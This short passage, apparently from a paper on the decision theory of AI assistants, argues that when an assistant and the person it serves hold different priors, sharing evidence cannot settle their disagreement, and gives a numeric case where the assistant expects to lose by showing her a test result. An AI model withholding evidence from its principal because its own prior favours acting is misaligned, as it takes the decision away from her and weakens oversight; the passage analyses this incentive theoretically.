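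Giving reasons also can't settle a disagreement that comes only from different priors, because the assistant has no further evidence to send. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that can report everything it observes can always leave the decision to her, but both players in their game start with the same prior. Here, she could know everything the assistant has observed and still decline after a bad result from the weak test, even though the assistant would act. The assistant then expects to lose 0.2 by showing her the test, while she expects to gain 0.05 by seeing it. A designer who requires the assistant to show it anyway lets her judge the evidence by her own prior, even if the assistant's may be better.
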